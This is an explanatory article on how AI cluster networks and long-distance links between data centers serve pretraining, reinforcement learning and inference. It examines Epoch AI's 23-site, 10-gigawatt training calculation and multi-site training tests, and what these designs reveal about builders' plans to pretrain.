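# What single-site AI clusters and links between data centers reveal about plans for pretraining

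## What pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference each need from a network

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized processors, with the power, cooling and cabling they need. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Companies use these chips for three main kinds of work. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts (called rollouts), and the training system adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Inference means running a model to produce output, for users or for rollouts.

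Builders seldom publish what they will run on a new site, but its layout is easier to find out, so outside observers have tried to work out builders' plans from satellite images, permits, equipment orders and the companies' own engineering posts. Standard pretraining requires all the chips to exchange results every few seconds, so it needs fast links among all of them. Inference and much of reinforcement learning break up into jobs that barely communicate. A builder who pays for one enormous network, or for very fast fiber between sites, would then seem to be planning large pretraining runs.

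### One step of synchronous pretraining

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Pretraining repeats one short routine many thousands of times:

1. The training system takes a batch of text, often several million tokens (words or pieces of words), and splits it among many identical copies of the model.
2. Each copy, on its own group of chips, predicts the text in its share, measures how wrong the predictions were, and works backwards to a gradient: a list of adjustments, one per parameter, that would have made the errors smaller.
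3. The copies add up their gradients in an exchange that engineers call an all-reduce. Every copy ends up with the same total.
4. Each copy applies the same update to its parameters, which keeps the copies identical, and the next step begins.

Engineers call this synchronous training, because no chip starts a new step until all of them have combined their gradients from the last one.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the minimum traffic for an all-reduce. With N copies of the model, each parameter requires N − 1 messages before any copy can hold the full sum, and another N − 1 to send that sum to the other copies. Each copy therefore receives an average of 2(N − 1)/N numbers per parameter, which is 1 for two copies and 1.98 for a hundred. Once there are many copies, adding more barely increases the load on each one, but the load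 still grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With many copies of a 200-billion-parameter model, each copy receives about 400 billion numbers at every step.

Each training step takes as long as its slowest participant. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that an ordinary step in Meta's large runs takes about 20 seconds. If one chip among 100,000 needs 22 seconds, the step takes 22 seconds for all of them. A single step can also involve many millions of transfers, and one late arrival can leave GPUs idle across the job, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

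The clearest evidence of how much time this wastes in practice comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,079 pretraining jobs from the first five months of 2024 to simulate how each would have run if all its workers had kept the same pace. Slow workers had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst-hit jobs wasted 45% of their resources. The network was mostly not the cause. Many of the delays came from uneven division of the model's layers, texts of different lengths and pauses for memory clean-up. But ByteDance had deliberately overbuilt the network on that cluster, so the study reveals little about how a job would run on slow links, though it is good evidence that lockstep magnifies any delay.

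Failures do more harm than slowdowns. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and in a fully synchronous job each failure stops everything for up to 10 minutes while the system restarts. That can leave only 8 minutes of work in every 18, or 44%. Their remedy takes only the affected copy of the model offline while the others continue, which raised the productive share to 80%. OpenAI addressed network failures with a protocol it calls MRC, which spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and drops a failed path within microseconds. Work that splits into independent pieces doesn't need such measures.

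### Dividing a model among chips

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so each "copy" in the routine above is spread across many chips. Engineers divide the work in four main ways, which differ greatly in how often the chips must exchange data.

*Data parallelism* splits the batch among copies of the model, as in the routine above. The copies exchange gradients once per step, and much of this exchange can happen while the chips are still computing.

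*Pipeline parallelism* assigns consecutive layers of the model to each chip or group of chips. Each of these stages passes its intermediate results to the next. Later stages sit idle until work reaches them, so engineers split the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share of time in a simple schedule as (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m), where p is the number of stages and m the number of microbatches. With four stages, the idle share is 43% for four microbatches and about 9% for 32.

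*Tensor parallelism* splits individual layers, giving each chip part of a single matrix multiplication. The chips must then combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says that tensor parallelism requires more frequent communication than any other method, and that engineers use it only over the fastest links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

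*Expert parallelism* places the sub-networks, or "experts", of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Its layers contain many experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them, so tokens travel to other chips and back at layer after layer.

In practice, training runs combine these methods. Epoch AI gives the example of the language model Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

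The table uses formulas from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph to roughly compare the total traffic per training step when each method in turn splits the work eight ways. The example is a hypothetical model with 100 layers, internal widths of 16,000 and 64,000, and about 205 billion parameters, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. The expert row assumes the same layer widths, with each token going to a single expert.

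| Method | When chips exchange data | Numbers moved per step | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Within every layer | About 180 trillion | Inside a rack or server |
| Expert | At every layer with experts | About 11 trillion | Inside a rack, or across racks in a building |
| Data | Once per step | About 2.9 trillion | Across buildings, and between sites if the link is fast enough |
| Pipeline | At each stage boundary, for every microbatch | About 0.9 trillion | Across racks in a building |

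Pipeline parallelism moves the least data, but it usually runs over shorter distances than data parallelism because its transfers are more likely to delay computation. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta places tensor parallelism innermost, expert and pipeline parallelism in the middle, and data parallelism outermost. Only part of the middle layer's traffic overlaps with computation, since a pipeline stage cannot start on a microbatch until it arrives. The gradient exchange in data parallelism is large, but most of it overlaps with computation.

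Engineers adapt these placements to the network they have, which makes it harder to infer the work from the network. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips, whose links inside each server run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 in the unrestricted design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company avoided tensor parallelism in training because of these slower links. It used a 16-way pipeline and 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers instead, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

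### Racks, sites and long-distance links

A link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second. Its latency is the delay before data arrives, about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber plus the time spent in switches. More fiber and better equipment increase bandwidth, but the distance between the two ends sets a minimum latency.

Delay affects some kinds of parallelism much more than others. Over 1,000 kilometers it is at least 5 milliseconds each way, which would add little to a 20-second step that exchanges gradients once. Tensor parallelism in the hypothetical 100-layer model needs at least one exchange per layer in both the forward and backward passes, so the same distance would add at least a second of waiting to every microbatch, and a step may contain dozens of microbatches.

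The industry calls networking inside a rack "scale-up", networking across a site "scale-out" and networking between sites "scale-across". In notes on training across clusters, Lockwood traces the last term to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Links within a rack are much faster than links between racks. NVIDIA lists 3.6 terabytes (28.8 terabits) per second for each GPU in its Vera Rubin racks, where any of the 72 GPUs can reach any other. Between racks, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits per second per GPU. That is nine times slower if the figure counts one direction of traffic, or eighteen times slower if it counts both.

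Across a site, the main difficulty is connecting so many chips through few switches. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes the solution that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted. They split each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight of 100 gigabits, which turns a switch with 64 fast ports into one with 512 slower ports. Eight parallel two-tier networks of these switches join 131,072 GPUs, and data crosses at most three switches, where a conventional design would need five or seven. Google Cloud says its Virgo Network links up to 134,000 TPUs, with 47 petabits per second of bandwidth between the two halves of the network. Chips linked by networks like these form a coherent cluster, which means they can run a single synchronous training job together.

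A coherent cluster can span several buildings, and Meta's engineers say that one with more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably will. Salpekar and colleagues report that, compared with two GPUs in the same rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as high between zones, and 30 times as high between buildings. Bandwidth falls less steeply. Links out of a zone have a bit over a third of the capacity that the chips inside could fill, whether the traffic goes to the next zone or the next building. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one zone or one building, so that only the gradient exchange crosses between buildings.

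In principle, the same logic extends to sites in different cities, where the size of the model and the length of a step determine how much fiber the exchange needs. Google Cloud advertises that it can connect more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, and Microsoft has built a dedicated fiber network between its AI data centers, including the sites it calls Fairwater. Still, according to a paper on power supply that Lockwood quotes, operators put the machines together in most of a data center, or in several data centers on the same electrical grid, because training jobs are large and synchronous.

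### Inference and reinforcement learning

Chatbot requests from different users are independent, so one copy of a model can answer a request in Texas while another copy answers one in Norway, without the two exchanging data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with a possible treaty, estimates that efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds of well-connected chips, compared with thousands for large-scale training. Only tokens have to travel between these groups of chips, and they amount to far less data than the gradients exchanged in training.

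Inference demands a lot of the network within a group of GPUs. *NUNA* (2026), a study of networks that join many GPUs, finds that exchanges in inference depend more on latency than on bandwidth, since the messages are small and a user is waiting for the next word. Si and colleagues put a typical exchange among experts at a few megabytes. Slides from the MVAPICH User Group's *MRC & MSCCL++* put communication between GPUs at 10–40% of inference time. A fast rack is therefore about as useful for serving a model as for training one, and NVIDIA sells it for both, so signs of pretraining have to come from the network between racks.

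The treaty survey bases a policy proposal on this gap. A country could build pods of tightly linked chips, but the bandwidth between pods would be capped, and inspectors and cameras would confirm the wiring. Such a site could serve models well but train large ones only badly. A slow network is better evidence that a site can't train large models than a fast network is that its owner plans to, but there are exceptions. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, pretrained a model of 8.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, over ordinary internet connections at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized run. They compressed the pipeline traffic about a hundredfold and did not exchange gradients at every step.

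Reinforcement learning's network needs fall between those of pretraining and inference. One set of chips, the trainer, updates the model. Another set runs the current version to generate rollouts, while an environment, such as a coding test or a search tool, responds to the model's actions and scores them. Finished rollouts go to the trainer, which sends back new parameters. In a conference talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Nan Jiang said that the trainer and rollout machines usually share one cluster, which may have no machines left when the rollouts need more. He described two kinds of available capacity, the "cathedral" of many GPUs in one region on a fast network, and the "sprawl" of cheaper or more available machines scattered across regions and providers.

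Rollouts are well suited to machines spread across many sites. Fireworks AI, which sells this kind of service and so has an interest in the answer, argues that the rollout machines need only the latest parameters, while the trainer may still need synchronous training. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes an extreme case, in which 14 Macs in four countries produced the rollouts and one GPU an ocean away did the training. But the trainer for a very large model works much as pretraining does, with a gradient exchange at the end of each step, and may need a tightly connected cluster of its own. Seeing such a cluster is therefore not enough to tell whether it is for pretraining or for the training half of reinforcement learning.

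### From a design to an intention

Suppose an observer sees that a site has a network joining 100,000 chips. How strongly this suggests that the builder plans large pretraining runs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such a network if the builder plans those runs divided by the probability of seeing it if the builder does not. Multiplying the observer's earlier odds that the builder plans such runs by this ratio gives the odds the observer should hold now.

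How strongly the network indicates a pretraining plan depends on how many builders without such a plan would also install it. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts from even odds and 90% of builders who plan pretraining would install the network. If 60% of other builders would install it too, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and the probability of a pretraining plan rises from 50% to just 60%. If only 10% of them would, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 90%. The engineering argument that pretraining needs the network supports only the estimate for builders who plan pretraining, so observers must also estimate the share of other builders who would install it.

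In the first case, the absence of the network would be stronger evidence than its presence. Builders who plan pretraining would omit it 10% of the time and other builders would omit it 40% of the time, so its absence would lower the probability that a site's builder plans pretraining from 50% to 20%.

The starting probability also matters. If a company that rents out computing capacity has a 20% chance of planning its own pretraining, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises that to 27% and a ratio of 9 raises it to 69%. Features count separately only if they are independent. Two independent features with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a 50% chance to 69%, but if a builder buys fast racks and a site-wide network as one standard package, the second feature adds no further evidence.

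There are reasons to think that the second probability is not small. Google Cloud describes its site-wide network as meant for both training and serving. Araujo and colleagues wanted full bandwidth between all parts of their hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster "to simplify workload placement", which would help with any mixture of jobs. A builder may also pay for a general-purpose network because it does not yet know what it will run, or because tenants will pay more for it. Cost suggests a lower probability, because serving models does not require a network across 100,000 chips, and a builder who planned only to serve models could save money by not building one.

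What a site can do, what it was designed for, what its owner says about it and what it actually runs are often confused. Google's million linked TPUs are a capability, and Google Cloud's published descriptions of them are statements by a seller with every reason to list as many uses as possible. Neither is a report that anybody has trained a model that way. The MRC network is better documented. The paper describing it opens with the delays that hold back synchronous pretraining, which is good evidence of a design aim, and later shows packet losses from the start of a 75,000-GPU pretraining job, which is evidence of use. OpenAI adds that it has trained several models with the protocol, and that the protocol runs at its site in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.

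A cluster's use can also change after it is built. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus as a training cluster on a single site and later rented it out.

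## A calculated 10-gigawatt pretraining run across 23 sites

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), by the AI research institute Epoch AI, describes how a company could pretrain one model on 10 gigawatts of chips spread over thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI concluded that the distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run. It therefore rejected the assumption that a large run needs all its chips in one place, which people usually make when they read giant clusters as a sign of pretraining.

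### The run and its timetable

No power plant in the United States produces 10 gigawatts, so Epoch AI added up the spare capacity of 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern half of the country. Each has roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, for a total of almost exactly 10 gigawatts. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect the data centers, one beside each plant. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would provide so much capacity, but offers them as evidence that companies could find similar amounts nearby.

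Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed, these could perform 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations in 100 days, about 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run up to then. The hypothetical model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects a real builder would use much of such a cluster for rollouts and synthetic data, which are easier to split across sites, but it chose pure pretraining as the hardest case.

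The sites use data parallelism, with each processing a share of every batch in proportion to its chips, so only gradients travel between sites. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, and finishing in 100 days leaves a little under 5 seconds for each. Epoch AI allowed 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second, for exchanging gradients between sites.

### How long the exchange takes

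The exchange splits the gradient into 23 pieces. For each piece, partial sums travel around the ring in both directions, with each site adding its own numbers, until they meet at one site, which sends the total back out. Different pieces meet at different sites, which keeps all the links busy at once. Each link carries 22/23 of the gradient in each direction, so a site receives a total of 1.91 numbers per parameter from its two neighbors, the minimum for 23 copies under the all-reduce formula in the previous section.

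Rounding 22/23 up to 1, the time for one exchange is:

exchange time = (parameters × bits per gradient) ÷ bandwidth + ring length × 5 microseconds per kilometer

Epoch AI assumed 16 bits per gradient and links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in each direction. The 72 trillion gradients come to 1.15 petabits, which take 0.19 seconds to send. The signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 kilometers, and switching at the 23 sites adds less than a thousandth of a second. The total is about 0.22 seconds, or 4.5% of the training step.

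Using a mixture of experts makes this harder because the sites have to exchange gradients for all its parameters, not just the active ones. A conventional model with 4 trillion parameters would need about the same computation per token, and its gradients would cross the link in about 0.01 seconds. With 32-bit gradients, the exchange for the mixture of experts would take 0.41 seconds, almost 9% of the step.

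Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. On land, a link of that capacity needs about 120 pairs of fibers, each carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. Xenos, of the optical-equipment maker Ciena, describes a real link between AI data centers that has hundreds of pairs, also with 64 channels on each. Nokia, a competitor, reports that new cables commonly held 288 pairs and that some builders now install up to 3,456. Even the smallest of the 23 sites could fill a 6-petabit link, because its racks could send out 44 petabits per second.

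The links are unusual mainly for their length. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) thought 5 petabits per second was reasonable between campuses in one region, but only 1 petabit per second between regions. At 1 petabit, each exchange in Epoch AI's run would take 1.2 seconds, and training would take a quarter longer.

### If the batch has to be smaller

The result depends most on the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 was 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the model, but with diminishing returns, and extra tokens add very little beyond a point called the critical batch size.

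Epoch AI took its figure from *Power Lines*, a 2025 paper in which Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained about 400 small models and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Their formula is 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, which gives 1.13 billion tokens for a run of 2,000 trillion. Their longest runs used about 550 billion tokens, so Epoch AI extrapolated the formula more than 3,600-fold. Another group's fit, which Bergsma and colleagues converted to their own definition, has nearly the same exponent and would give 1.8 billion. This agreement supports the trend among small models, but neither group tested anything near this size.

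The table shows what smaller batches would do to the same 100-day run if the exchange never overlapped with computation.

| Tokens per batch | Computing time per step | Exchange at 6 petabits per second, as a share of computing time | Bandwidth that would hold the share to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.75 s | 4.5% | 5.4 petabits per second |
| 550 million | 2.38 s | 9% | 12 petabits per second |
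| 220 million | 0.95 s | 23% | 49 petabits per second |
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 79% | None, since travel time alone is 9% |

Adding fiber can't shorten the 24 milliseconds that signals spend traveling. For batches below about 110 million tokens, that travel time uses up the whole 5% allowance, and the only remedies are to shorten the ring or overlap the exchange with computation. Patel and colleagues likewise expected latency to become the long-term limit, because adding fibers to a trench is cheap.

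A builder may well want a smaller batch. Under Bergsma and colleagues' definition, training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of tokens needed to reach a given quality, while a batch one-fifth that size takes only 20% more than the minimum. If the critical size for this run is 1.1 billion tokens, a builder could reach the same quality with 1,200 trillion tokens in batches of 220 million. Computing would take 60 days instead of 100, and exchanges between sites would add 14 days, for a total of 74, compared with about 105 for Epoch AI's version. With the smaller batch, a single campus would take about 60 days, so spreading the run across 23 sites would add 23% to the training time, up from 5% in Epoch AI's version.

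That comparison assumes that the chips work just as efficiently on small batches, which is doubtful. A batch of 220 million tokens is about 60 tokens per GPU. In earlier work on data movement, Epoch AI estimated that three-month runs become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, less than half the size of this run, and named larger batches as the most promising way to exceed that limit. The 10-gigawatt calculation assumes that coordination inside each site is already solved. A single campus would face the same difficulty, so it casts more doubt on the run itself than on splitting it across sites.

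The supply of text could also require a smaller batch. In *what o3 becomes by 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, guesses that at least 50 trillion tokens of web text are of some use and that a model can still learn something from 15 repetitions. That gives 750 trillion tokens, so a run of 2,000 trillion would need more repetition, synthetic text or other kinds of data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that repetition favors smaller batches. Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with batches of 262,000 tokens, about a third to a fifth of the size given by formulas for unrepeated data. That ratio may not apply here, because her models were tiny and she also found that tight deadlines favor larger batches. If it did, the exchange would add about 14–23% to the computing time.

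### Overlap and broken links

Epoch AI conservatively assumed that computation stops during the exchange. In practice, the sites could begin sending gradients for the model's last layers while still computing those for earlier ones. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits. With good overlap, most of a 0.22-second exchange could take place during computation, even in a one-second step.

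Link failures could delay the run more than the calculation allows for. Epoch AI estimated that damaged data would require about one retransmission per exchange, adding a millisecond, but it listed outages only as a general disadvantage of dispersed training. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 23 links is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that the run stops whenever one fails. All the links would then be working only 79% of the time. With 0.1% downtime per link, that would rise to 98%. The run would therefore need either very dependable links or a way to continue when one fails.

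*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), a study of the networks that a $100 billion data center would require, concludes that training at that scale is technically possible but requires new methods of moving data between sites. Nokia warns that synchronous training can limit the distance between data centers. Cisco's Bill Gartner, interviewed in Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics*, says a single unstable link can waste GPU time across a cluster. Both companies sell network equipment and benefit from such concerns, but the 79% figure shows that the concerns are reasonable.

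### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that digging the trench and laying the fiber costs about $60,000 per kilometer, of which only $6,700 is for the fiber itself. Over 4,800 kilometers, that comes to $290 million. Switches add $120 million, for a total of $410 million.

For comparison, the article puts the construction cost of the data centers at $90 billion. It also quotes a price of about $12 million per megawatt, which would make $120 billion for 10,000 megawatts. The totals differ because, according to a footnote, the price is per megawatt that reaches the computing equipment, while the 10 gigawatts also include cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes 1.35 watts in total for every watt of computing, so 10 gigawatts supports 7.4 gigawatts of equipment. At the more exact price of $11.7 million per megawatt, construction would cost $87 billion. (The footnote has 7.7 gigawatts,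 which doesn't fit the 1.35 ratio but does produce the $90 billion.) The network costs about 0.5% as much as the buildings on either figure, and under 0.2% as much as the buildings and the $150 billion of racks together.

However, the network estimate leaves out some expensive parts, including transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Data Center Frontier reports that these sometimes cost more than the switch ports they serve. Each link would need 7,500 transceivers at each end, for a total of 345,000 around the ring. At an illustrative price of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion and bring the network's cost to about 2.4% of the cost of the buildings.

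Epoch AI's allowance for amplifiers, at most $4.8 million, also looks low. Long routes need an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers, according to Patel and colleagues, so the ring would have at least 48 stations, each serving 120 fiber pairs. That leaves about $830 per pair at each station. If Epoch AI's price of $500 to $1,000 per kilometer is really for one pair, the amplifiers would cost between $290 million and $580 million.

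With these additions, we can't be sure that the network would cost "less than 1%" of construction, but it would still cost only about 1% of what the builder spends on buildings and chips.

### A smaller estimate for one gigawatt

Nesov's *what o3 becomes by 2028* suggests that about 300 terabits per second might be enough for a 1-gigawatt training system. That is one-twentieth of Epoch AI's figure for a 10-gigawatt run.

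Nesov started from Meta's Llama 3 405B, which took about 6 seconds per step and would have had about 1.6 terabytes of gradients to exchange. A system of 500,000 newer chips would have 80 times the computing power. Under the usual rule that the best model size grows with the square root of computation, the model would be 9 times larger, with about 15 terabytes of gradients. Faster racks would also shorten the step about 2.5 times. Nesov allowed 1 second of the original 6 for the exchange, which shrinks to 0.4 seconds. Sending 15 terabytes in that time requires 300 terabits per second.

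The two estimates are closer than they appear. Epoch AI's run has almost ten times as much gradient data and sends it in half the time, which explains the 20-fold difference in bandwidth. Nesov also let the exchange take about a sixth of the training step, and under Epoch AI's 5% limit his system would need about 1 petabit per second.

Nesov's figure of 300 terabits per second fits on six of the fiber pairs that Epoch AI assumed, so a cable with hundreds of pairs could carry the gradients of a 1-gigawatt pretraining run on a small part of its capacity. An observer counting fibers could not tell whether a company planned to use the cable this way.

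### A cheap link as an option

When a link costs so little compared with the sites it joins, a builder may buy it without a firm plan to pretrain across them. Suppose the ability to train one model on all 23 sites were worth $12 billion to the builder, or 5% of the $240 billion cost of the buildings and racks. At $410 million, the network pays for itself if the chance of using it that way is more than about 3.4%. Adding the illustrative $1.7 billion of transceivers raises the break-even chance to about 18%. An observer who sees the network could conclude that the builder took such a run seriously, but not that the builder had scheduled one.

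Epoch AI expects permits for fiber across several states to be complicated, so a company that waits until it needs a link may wait a long time. It therefore makes sense to lay the fiber early and include spare capacity. At Epoch AI's prices, doubling the number of fiber pairs would add only about $32 million to the cost of the ring. Patel and colleagues describe how operators often light a few wavelengths at first and leave the rest of the capacity for later. Working transceivers are better evidence than fiber in the ground, since a builder has less reason to buy them before there is traffic to carry.

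Still, a petabit link over thousands of kilometers is some evidence of plans for synchronous training, because builders who plan only to serve models have little use for one. Short links are weaker evidence because they have more uses. In *AI drives new demands on optical networks, Ciena says* (Tomás, 2026), Ciena's product chief says the most immediate pressure is on networks within metropolitan areas, which connect nearby data centers and give customers access to several clouds.

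### Why builders concentrate or disperse their sites

Epoch AI considers dispersed pretraining feasible but expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get them. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save progress. Companies with many sites must also get permits under different rules and find skilled workers in each place. A single campus is safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, while a new method that needed much more communication might work only on a campus. Epoch AI points to a data center that the developer Crusoe is building in Wyoming, which is planned for 1.8 gigawatts and designed so that it could grow to 10.

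Electricity is the main reason to spread training across sites. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year, when other demand peaks. That capacity is scattered over many places. Dispersed training can use it fairly well, because a site that has to cut back can take a smaller share of the batch while the others take more.

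Utilities have their own reasons to favor smaller sites. A utility that builds power lines for one enormous customer loses heavily if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. If a smaller site closes, the utility can more easily find new buyers for its few hundred megawatts. Very large loads can also destabilize a regional grid, and even the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances.

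Splitting the run across 23 sites would not necessarily shorten the wait for grid power. Epoch AI reports that utilities take more than 55 months to process requests for 200 megawatts or more, and all 23 of its sites are above that size. Splitting the run would save time only if building beside a plant with spare capacity got the sites through the queue faster. Some companies have started with their own gas generators instead of waiting for the grid, though Epoch AI knew of no AI data center planned with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

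Epoch AI expects single sites to reach gigawatt scale first. It expects builders who want more than 10 gigawatts to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers, and NVIDIA has tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

These reasons about power apply whatever the chips will be used for. A company that plans only to serve models faces the same queues and cautious utilities, and it also saves on permits and staff by building in one place. If power decides the layout, builders will choose the same layout whether or not they plan to pretrain, so it isn't evidence either way. The layout is more informative when a builder goes against the local incentives, for example by paying extra to bring 2 gigawatts to one campus when four smaller sites could have had power sooner.

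The absence of a giant campus is similarly weak evidence against pretraining. At 10 gigawatts, there may be no single site available, in which case even a builder intent on pretraining would have to use several. If a builder could easily have had a larger site, choosing several small ones would suggest that pretraining was not the priority, because that choice gives up some freedom to use communication-heavy methods.

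## Tests of training one model in distant data centers

Several groups have trained a model in data centers hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart, or simulated the delays between such sites on a single machine. Some kept standard synchronous training and exchanged data between sites while computation continued. Others let the sites train separately for many steps and then merged the results, which needs far less bandwidth but changes what the model learns. All the models were far smaller than the 72-trillion-parameter one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt calculation.

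### Synchronous training between Chicago and Virginia

The largest model in these tests was Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters. NVIDIA used it in 2025 to demonstrate new training software. For a baseline, its engineers trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. They then used 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. (NVIDIA also lists 375 servers with eight GPUs each, which would make 3,000.)

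The two-site run kept just over 96% of the baseline's throughput. Its GPUs did useful arithmetic at 49% of their peak speed, compared with 51% in Chicago alone. A run that takes 100 days at one site would therefore take about four days longer across two. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites, about twice the minimum for 1,000 kilometers of fiber, so the cable probably followed an indirect route.

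The software combined gradients through a hierarchical all-reduce, which has three stages:

1. Within each data center, the chips add up their gradients and divide the result among themselves, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with the chip that holds the same slice at the other site, and both add the two together.
3. Within each data center, the chips share the finished slices.

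Only the second stage used the long link, sending one set of gradients in each direction no matter how many copies of the model each site held. The software also cut this exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips did other work. Each site kept its own full set of the optimizer's running averages, which help determine each update, so no chip had to fetch them from the other city.

NVIDIA did not publish the link's bandwidth, the type of GPU or the length of the run. One set of 16-bit gradients for this model comes to 5.4 terabits. If a step took 10 seconds and the exchange overlapped completely with computation, the link would need about 0.54 terabits per second, which a single 800-gigabit-per-second channel could carry. The test is good evidence that software can hide a 21-millisecond delay, but it may not have needed much bandwidth. With 30 times as many chips and the same batch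 size, each step would take one-thirtieth as long and the exchange would need 30 times the bandwidth.

A short test also provides little evidence about failures. Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, as Avraham and colleagues note. At the same rate per chip, 3,072 GPUs would run for about 16 hours between interruptions, so a test of a few hours would probably have none. Over several months, the link would also fail or slow down at times. NVIDIA sells the chips and the networks, and it chose which results to publish. Its suggestion that such systems could eventually join more than 500,000 GPUs is a forecast.

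NVIDIA also didn't compare the two models' quality, but this matters less because synchronous training computes essentially the same updates wherever the chips are. The two-site model should therefore learn as well as the other.

### Splitting the layers between sites

A hierarchical all-reduce sends gradients over the long link. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is usually better to split the model's layers between the sites. One site would hold the first half of the layers and the other the second, so only pipeline traffic would cross the link.

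With two sites, data parallelism sends N numbers in each direction per step, where N is the number of parameters. A pipeline sends d numbers in each direction for every token, where d is the model's internal width. The pipeline therefore sends less than data parallelism if the batch has fewer than N/d tokens. N/d is 25 million for Llama 3 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3, based on the model sizes that Chen and colleagues list. Mixtures of experts favor the pipeline because extra experts add parameters without making the model wider.

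Pipeline transfers are also easier to overlap with computation than gradient exchange is, because they are spread over the whole step. Gradients are complete only after the last microbatch, when little computation is left to run during their exchange.

Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B at two sites. On a link of 32 gigabits per second, pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times faster than data parallelism. At 512 gigabits per second, it was 1.3 times slower than training at a single site, and above about 8 terabits per second the two methods performed almost equally. Delays between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage's forward pass on a microbatch took about 109 milliseconds.

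CrossPipe is a scheduler. Ordinary pipelines process microbatches in a fixed order designed for short delays. Over a long link, the stages at each site have to wait for the other site, and these waits add up over the microbatches. CrossPipe measures the computing times and the link, then finds an order that gives each stage other microbatches to process while it waits.

In tests on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, with artificial delays between two halves of the machine, CrossPipe cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with older schedules that used the same amount of memory. Doubling both the memory and the batch size helped further, because more microbatches could be in progress at once. In the harshest two-site setting, the doubling cut the time per microbatch from 0.196 to 0.145 seconds, still 23% longer than the best older schedule needed without any delay.

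These measurements used 32 GPUs and no real long-distance link. Chen and colleagues also reported the fastest of 64 training steps to remove the effects of network noise, but a training run over a real link would be subject to that noise for months.

Splitting the layers also leaves neither site with a complete model, so training stops if one site or the link fails. With data parallelism, the surviving site can continue alone.

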